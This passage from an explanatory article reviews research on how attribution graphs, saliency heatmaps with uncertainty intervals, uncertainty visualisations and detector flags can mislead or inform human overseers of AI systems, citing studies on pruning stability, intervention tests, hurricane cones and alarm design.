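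Most published diagrams also combine several features into one labeled box, called a supernode. For the "DAG" prompt, the researchers grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, mattered here. Grouping removes detail that would distract from the mechanism. The researchers found that no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed, and they acknowledge that grouping is somewhat subjective.

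A group's label can also make its members look more specific than they are. One feature in a "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Including it was defensible because it was active on his name in that prompt, but a reader who sees only the box would not guess that it responds more strongly to another word. A supernode's label simplifies a group of features in the same way that a short label on a feature page simplifies a single feature.

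Automatic grouping would at least apply the same rules to every graph. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by what activates them and how they affect the output. Birardi and Paulo test each feature on a few related prompts and use fixed rules to give it a role and a name. For the Dallas prompt, their program placed 458 features in eight groups. These features carried 53 percent of the influence from prompt to answer, compared with 30 percent for the person's 21 features. The automatic diagram covers more of the computation but puts an average of 57 features in each box.

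### How much of a graph survives a change of settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, asked how much of a graph depends on the pruning settings. He made one attribution graph for each prompt, pruned it in several ways, and scored every edge by how often it survived:

stability of an edge = number of pruned graphs that contain it / number of pruned graphs

Edges with a stability of 1 appear in every version and form what Parekh calls the consensus graph. He used 50 prompts with Gemma 2 2B and 20 with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. All the prompts were short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia. He compared 3, 5, 9 or 25 settings, depending on the analysis.

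With three settings, only 2.5 percent of the edges appeared in every version, and 73 percent appeared in fewer than half. Much of this follows from the choice of settings. The node and edge cutoffs were 0.6 and 0.95, then 0.8 and 0.98, then 0.9 and 0.99, so each looser graph contained all of the stricter ones. The "stable" edges were therefore the edges of the strictest graph, and the 73 percent were edges that only the loosest setting kept. The same is true of the twelve nodes. With cutoffs of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the top three appear in every version, which a reader could already tell from the ranking.

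Parekh recognized this problem and also used settings that were strict on nodes but loose on edges, or the reverse. Across nine such settings, pairs of pruned graphs shared on average 33 percent of their combined edges for Gemma and 35 percent for Llama. This is better evidence that settings matter, because neither graph has to contain the other. Two overseers who made different but defensible choices could see mostly different edges.

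Parekh reports that the consensus graph was about one-fortieth the size of all the versions combined. With nine settings, it retained 81 percent of the total edge weight for Gemma and 89 percent for Llama. It retained more weight than an equally large set of the most influential edges on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of 20 Llama prompts.

The pruned graph also beat the same number of randomly chosen edges on all 20 Llama prompts, but on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. The Gemma result is hard to explain, because a random fortieth of the edges should hold roughly a fortieth of the weight and should almost never beat a graph that retains 81 percent. Until someone explains it, the figures for retained weight deserve some caution.

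A test on the model gives more direct support. For 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus graph's nodes with activations from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Replacing every node that appeared in any version of the graph produced the largest shift, 34.2, and the consensus nodes produced 57 percent of that.

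Stability is still a poor guide to how much any one edge matters. The rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The best single setting for each prompt also retained more than the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts, although nobody could know that setting in advance. The study gives good reason to distrust an edge that appears at only one setting, but appearing at all of them is much less reason to trust it. Pruning a graph nine times and comparing the results added only about 5 percent to the computing time.

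### Testing a graph on the model

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that these graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Lindsey and colleagues call them "circuit hypotheses" that researchers should check by intervention, which means steering some features to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. An arbitrary cutoff does less harm if overseers treat a graph as a list of things to test. It might still make them miss a mechanism, but a test could rule out a false one.

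Many of these tests have succeeded. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Gemma 2 2B and strengthened California features, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, and the probability of Austin fell from 44 to 9 percent. For the problem 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed Haiku's features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, as if adding 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

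They also checked more broadly by switching off every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A node's total influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did. This supports using influence to decide what to keep.

Some successful intervention tests prove less than they seem to, because they usually freeze attention, as the graph does, and a direct edge between two features is then "nearly forced" to be confirmed. An intervention really tests whether the effect continues to later features and the output, and the evidence for that is weaker. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original respond similarly, but the differences grow considerably over further layers. A long chain in a graph is therefore less certain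 than a short one, even if both look equally solid on the screen.

Researchers also have some freedom in how they run the tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero barely changed the answer. In the "DAG" example, reversing the feature for "say A" had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required a push five times as strong. The researchers attribute this partly to the "say A" group containing only one feature, which influences the output indirectly. More generally, they suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely.

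Birardi and Paulo compared labeled groups of features with the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels. On prompts about 49 other states, they suppressed the features for each state and strengthened features from the Dallas graph to see whether the model would answer "Austin". The person's groups worked for 38 states and the automatic groups for 40. The most influential features worked for at most 6, even when they used 100 or more.

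The gap is partly due to extra attempts. For each state, the researchers tried seven combinations of the labeled groups and counted a success if any of them worked, but they tried the most influential features only as a single set. Counting individual attempts, the person's groups still succeeded 26 percent of the time and the automatic groups 30 percent, compared with 12 percent for the best set of influential features. This suggests that the most influential nodes do not always carry the specific content of an answer. A display that put them first could draw attention to nodes with a more general role and away from the Texas features.

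The automatic groups also worked less well on some other subjects. With the best combination for each pair, they redirected the answer in 73 percent of swaps between US states and 78 percent between books, but only 19 percent between paintings. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the weaker results.

In their random controls for three of the four subjects, strengthening and suppressing random features weakened the original answer even more than changing the labeled ones did, but rarely produced the intended new answer. So losing an answer when someone suppresses a feature is weak evidence for the path in the graph. Changing the answer from Austin to Sacramento is much stronger evidence, because random damage is unlikely to produce a specific correct alternative.

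*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that switching off a single feature of a cross-layer transcoder usually has no effect, because other features do similar work. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when switched off alone. An overseer who switches off one suspicious feature and sees no change should therefore test related features together before deciding that the path isn't real.

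## Showing how sure an explanation is

An overseer who sees a strong color in a heatmap could take it to mean that the patch has a large attribution score, that the model is confident in its prediction, or that the explanation is reliable. A standard heatmap shows only the score, often scaled relative to the highest score in the same image.

Two photographs labeled "beagle" could have identical heatmaps even if the model gave the label a probability of 95 percent for one and 40 percent for the other. Neither heatmap would show how much its scores might change if someone recalculated them with a different reference image.

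Some readers probably do confuse these things, judging by how the neurosurgeons in Khan and colleagues' study rated a saliency map fairly highly for showing a prediction's accuracy. A designer can easily print the model's confidence beside the picture, but showing how reliable the scores are takes more work because someone has to measure their reliability first.

### Why the same prediction can get different scores

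Some methods rely on random sampling. LIME randomly alters copies of the photograph. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, does much the same but weights the copies so that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline value. A second run of either method draws different copies and gives different scores. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For the same defendant, LIME's scores from 100 altered copies contradicted its scores from 2,000.

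The baseline also affects the scores. Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero when the baseline is a black image, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, but the same pixel could score highly against a gray one. More computation won't settle which score is right, since each is relative to a different baseline. SHAP's baseline usually comes from a background sample of other cases, so redrawing that sample can change the scores too.

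Attributions can also vary when a network is retrained, because its initial weights are chosen at random. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), nearly equally good models that differ only in their initial weights often have markedly different attributions.

Researchers can separate these sources by varying one at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes tests that redraw the background sample for a fixed model, and others that retrain the model with fixed explanation settings. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) explains that SHAP always gives the same logistic regression model the same scores, so any variation in those scores comes from retraining. LIME adds some variation of its own.

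A margin of error that reflects only one source of variation can make a result look far too certain. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compares attribution methods on a gaze-direction task. The margin of error was about 0.10 degrees when the researchers resampled the test images and about 0.58 degrees, nearly six times as wide, when they compared models trained with different seeds. These margins describe a difference between methods across many images, so the ratio may not hold for the score of a single patch.

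Which source of variation matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. An auditor deciding whether to approve one finished model can ignore variation from retraining, because nobody will retrain it before release. A researcher who claims that networks trained on a set of X-rays rely on the lungs needs to account for that variation, because the claim covers more than one trained network.

### Putting intervals on scores

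The simplest measurement is to run the method several times and compare the results. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) defines a repeatability score for attributions that explain why a model is uncertain, and the same formula would work for ordinary attributions:

repeatability = average similarity between the original explanation and M reruns with different seeds

A value of 1 means the reruns agree perfectly with the original. But this is a single number for the whole explanation, so an overseer would not know which patches were unstable.

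Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which fit the same linear models as LIME and KernelSHAP but use Bayesian statistics to estimate an interval for each coefficient, or score. A 95 percent interval should, 95 percent of the time, contain the score that the method would reach with unlimited sampling.

Suppose the top three of the twelve patches, which score 40, 12 and 9, had intervals of 34 to 46, 7 to 17 and 4 to 14. The first patch would clearly rank highest, but the order of the other two would be uncertain. A heatmap without the intervals would still show the second patch as stronger than the third.

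Slack and colleagues tested the intervals on two tables of personal records, four kinds of photographs and seven handwritten digits. They computed the intervals from 100 altered copies of each input and counted how often the intervals contained the score from 10,000 copies. Across the thirteen cases, BayesLIME's intervals contained the score 91.4 to 97.2 percent of the time. BayesSHAP's ranged from 87.9 to 98.4 percent and fell below 90 percent in four cases. The intervals are therefore reasonably accurate, though BayesSHAP's were sometimes too narrow.

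The method can also estimate how many copies it needs for an interval of a given width:

copies needed = 4s² / (k × (W / z)²)

Here s² measures how badly the linear model fits the real model's predictions, k is the average similarity of the copies to the original, W is the width the user wants, and z depends on the confidence level. Halving the width takes four times as many copies. For images of the digit 4, the number needed for the stricter widths ranged from 200 to 20,000. If software uses the same number of copies for every image, some heatmaps will be much less certain than others, and viewers won't be able to tell which from the colors.

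A score can be misleading even when its interval is narrow. The interval shrinks toward zero width as the number of copies grows, even if a linear model poorly approximates what the real model does near that input. BayesLIME measures this misfit separately, and more sampling does not remove it. If a display showed only the intervals, many overseers would probably mistake the precision of the calculation for how well the explanation describes the model.

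Slack and colleagues also ran a study in which they hid the parts of handwritten digits that LIME or BayesLIME had marked as most important and asked 31 students and researchers to name the digit. Participants were wrong 25.7 percent of the time with LIME and 30.7 percent with BayesLIME, which suggests that BayesLIME had found slightly more important parts. The study did not test how people read intervals, because participants were not shown any.

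### Combining repeated explanations

*RoSHAP* (2026) combines many runs into one explanation. It recomputes SHAP scores on resampled data and favors features that are consistently active, strong and stable. An example from an image classifier shows three maps, computed from 50 runs, beside the photograph: the median score, the standard deviation, and a "robust" score that combines strength with stability.

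The separate maps of strength and stability are more informative than the robust map, which combines them. A medium-colored patch in the combined map could mean a strong score that varied a lot or a weaker one that hardly varied, and an overseer might want to investigate the first but ignore the second. Parekh's stability measure for graph edges avoids this ambiguity by keeping each edge's strength as a separate number.

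Averaging across methods can hide disagreement as well. *MESD* (2026) normalizes the scores from several methods, such as SHAP and LIME, and takes a weighted average. If one of two methods gave a patch 0.6 and the other gave it 0, equal weighting would produce 0.3, the same as if both had given it 0.3. The averaged heatmap might look smoother and more settled than either original, but the overseer would no longer see the disagreement, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong.

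### What readers make of a drawn boundary

A designer could show uncertainty about a highlighted region by drawing a boundary around everything that might belong to it. The US National Hurricane Center has done this for years by drawing a cone around a storm's predicted path. The storm's center has about a two-thirds chance of staying inside the cone, which widens further into the forecast because later positions are harder to predict.

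Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested whether people mistake the widening cone for a growing storm. They analyzed the answers of 179 students, who saw either a cone or an ensemble display, which draws many possible paths as separate lines. Seventy percent of the cone group said the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39 percent of the ensemble group. The widening means that forecasters are becoming less certain about the path. Thirty-nine percent of the cone group said the display showed this, compared with 53 percent of the ensemble group.

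The cone also affected estimates for particular places. Students saw an oil rig on the map and estimated how large or how strong the storm would be when it reached the rig. When the rig was at the center of the path, students shown the cone raised their size estimates by 0.69 steps more on a nine-step scale than students shown the lines, and their strength estimates by 0.85 steps more.

The center of a storm leaves the cone about a third of the time, and a storm does damage far from its center. Readers may also make the serious mistake of treating the edge of the cone as the limit of danger. This experiment can't show whether they do, because the instructions told students to assume that the storm would hit the rig. None of the other studies cited here tested it either.

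Separate lines caused a different error. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two rigs would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the center of the forecast was always the better choice. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a line ran through the nearer one, but in 304 of 688 when a line ran through the farther one. The lines were only a sample of possible paths, but students gave too much weight to any rig that a line touched. A third experiment, which let 35 students answer that the damage would be equal, found the same bias.

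Padilla and colleagues conclude that boundaries of this kind work best where readers can't mistake them for physical ones. Readers could make that mistake with a saliency map, because its positions are places in a photograph. If a designer drew a wide outline to show uncertainty about the edge of an important region, an overseer might conclude that the model had relied on a large region. Drawing one outline for each of several runs could lead overseers to overweight whichever outline fitted the object. Fading may be safer than either. *Where Are You?* describes faded displays as one response to misread error bars, and notes that the blue circle around a phone's location can be read as a similar 95 percent interval with a hard edge.

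### Colors that merge as uncertainty grows

A color scale can also show uncertainty. A bivariate map might use hue for the value and saturation for its uncertainty, so that uncertain values look washed out. In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, Correll, Moritz and Heer propose a scale that also has fewer colors for uncertain values. It might have eight colors for the most certain values, four for less certain ones, and one for the least certain.

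This is a form of binning, but it removes distinctions that the data can't support. If the patches that score 12 and 9 had wide intervals, they would get the same color, and a reader would have no reason to rank them.

Correll and colleagues tested the palettes in two online experiments with 48 participants and 2,112 trials. In one, people looked for places on a map with a given value and uncertainty. In the other, they placed ships on a map of predicted danger. People gave uncertainty more weight and chose safer positions with the new palettes than with ordinary bivariate maps. This extra caution helps only if people would otherwise have taken too much risk.

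Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested whether a display hides patterns that the data don't support, which is closer to the question an overseer faces. They adapted the color-blindness test in which a digit appears among colored dots. The difference between the digit and its background ranged from none to large, and each dot's value had a standard deviation from 1 to 5. A good display should make the digit harder to see as the standard deviation rises. The 137 participants each judged 125 pictures in five designs. The last column of the table shows the study's estimates, converted to percentages.

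| Display | How it shows uncertainty | Odds of reading the digit, per added unit of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | Not at all | No significant change |
| Bivariate map | Changes the saturation | No significant change |
| Value-suppressing palette | Merges similar colors | 92 percent lower |
| Pixel map | Splits each area into many possible values | 50 percent lower |
| Transparency map | Lays many possible values over one another | 45 percent lower |

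The bivariate map showed uncertainty without making unsupported patterns harder to see. The value-suppressing palette did hide patterns, but mainly at the highest uncertainty, where every picture turned a single color, which also hid digits that a statistical test would have detected. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) explains that what such a palette hides depends on where the designer merges the colors, so the designer must know in advance which pattern should disappear. On a heatmap, a bad setting could hide the patch that scores 40 merely because its score varied somewhat between runs.

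Pixel and transparency maps followed the statistical tests more closely, though they still showed too much at high uncertainty and too little at low uncertainty. A designer could adapt the pixel map by splitting each patch of a heatmap into small squares and coloring each square by the score from a different run. The more a patch's scores varied between runs, the more speckled it would look. The speckling would be hard to read on top of a photograph. The idea also extrapolates from the study by Mason and colleagues, which used invented data in which every dot in a picture was equally uncertain.

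### Yes-or-no flags

Overseers of language models often see a flag instead of a map. A detector gives every output a continuous score, and the software flags those above a cutoff. Like a binary mask, the flag makes borderline and extreme cases look the same. It also looks conclusive, although how often it is right depends heavily on how rare bad outputs are.

Take a detector that catches 90 percent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. If one output in 1,000 is bad, then 100,000 outputs include 100 bad ones and 99,900 good ones. The detector flags 90 of the bad outputs and 999 of the good ones. The share of flags that are right is:

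90 / (90 + 999) = 0.083, or about 8 percent

An overseer who knows only the 90 percent and the 1 percent could easily expect most flags to be right. With the same detector, the share changes enormously with the rate of bad outputs:

| Rate of bad outputs | Correct flags per 100,000 outputs | False flags per 100,000 outputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 950 | 83 percent |
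| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 percent |

A developer who tests a detector on a collection with many bad outputs will therefore see far more reliable flags than an overseer will in use. Flags are still useful when only one in 1,000 outputs is bad. A flag raises the chance that an output is bad from 0.1 to 8.3 percent, and reviewing the 1,089 flagged outputs is much easier than reviewing all 100,000. But the display should present a flag only as a reason to review the output.

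A graded flag could make the review more efficient. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring flagged outputs include 60 bad ones, and the other 989 include 30. An overseer who started with the top level would find 60 of the 90 bad outputs in the first 100, while a plain flag wouldn't show which outputs to read first. Printing the raw score would be riskier, because many readers would take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90 percent chance that the output is bad. The software can print a real probability only if someone has checked the scores against labeled outputs and adjusted for how rare bad outputs are.

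### Two-state and graded alarms

Human-factors researchers have studied the same choice in alarm systems. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, explain that designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing a critical event. Most alarms are therefore false, and operators start to respond slowly or not at all, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

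Their own experiment shows that people can misjudge how much to rely on even a simple red or green signal. Eighty students sorted faulty products from good ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. Half had an aid that was right 90 percent of the time, better than they could do alone, yet they relied on it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right reduced this problem. The other half used their aid even though it was right only 70 percent of the time, worse than their own judgment, and they did so with or without feedback.

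Half of the products in that experiment were faulty. If only one in 1,000 had been faulty, fewer than 1 percent of the better aid's red signals would have been right. Overseers looking for rare failures could therefore see many more false alarms than these students did, and might trust the signals even less.

A graded alarm has three or more levels, each indicating a different likelihood that something is wrong. Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe these levels as a way to reduce the operator's uncertainty about whether an alarm is false. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, compared three- and four-level alarms with two-state alarms that had either a lenient or a strict threshold. Participants did a second task at the same time.

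Compared with the lenient two-state alarm, the four-level alarm and the strict two-state alarm both helped people and machine together tell real events from false ones, but the three-level alarm did not. Zirk and colleagues found that people missed the fewest events with the strict alarm, even though a strict threshold makes the alarm itself miss more. People may have taken its rare alarms more seriously and watched more closely when it was silent. This suggests that designers should try moving the cutoff before adding levels.

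Other evidence also favors fewer false alarms. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, care providers responded to a larger share of alarms when the thresholds fitted the patient's condition and produced fewer alarms, though each group had only 15 people. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants in an experiment with false alarms ignored road hazard warnings, whether the system was more or less reliable.

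Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, set up a comparison of two-state alarms, graded alarms and automated decisions in simulated subway security. That is closer to AI oversight, but the operators were judging bags rather than the AI. None of the studies cited here compared two-state with graded flags on people who had to judge an AI, as an overseer does.

### The case for and against showing uncertainty

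The main argument for showing uncertainty is that it could make readers better calibrated, meaning confident when the evidence is strong and doubtful when it is weak. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) offers some support. In that study, 17 people used six kinds of map to decide how much to cut back their physical activity, and they cut back more when the map showed uncertainty. As with the ship-placing task, this shows that people were more cautious, but not whether their decisions were better.

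Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, found that 161 people generally trusted maps less when fuzzy symbols showed that the data were uncertain. More uncertainty lowered trust further, but people trusted maps with mostly low uncertainty as much as maps that showed none. The fuzzy symbols made people question the data's accuracy more than the mapmaker's honesty. For oversight, this lower trust is closer to what a designer should want, because people became more doubtful when they had reason to, though a company might see it as a reason to leave uncertainty out.

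Extra information can also overload people. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which trust rose as the display added more forecasts, then leveled off and fell as it became more complex. Readers may also ignore some of the information. In *Taken By Surprise?* (Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison, 2023), 300 people were each given one of three kinds of map, including one with a value-suppressing palette. The participants' comments suggest that many used only some of the measures shown. An overseer with hundreds of explanations to review might similarly ignore a column of intervals.

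Readers can't tell a stable explanation from an unstable one if the display leaves out uncertainty. Leaving it out won't necessarily make them more confident, since even crisp classes had no consistent effect on confidence in the terrain-map experiment.

None of the studies cited here tested whether overseers of an AI system make better judgments when the same explanations are shown with their uncertainty than without it. A useful test would include both stable and unstable explanations and check overseers' judgments of each. If it used only unstable ones, a display that made people doubt every explanation would appear to work.
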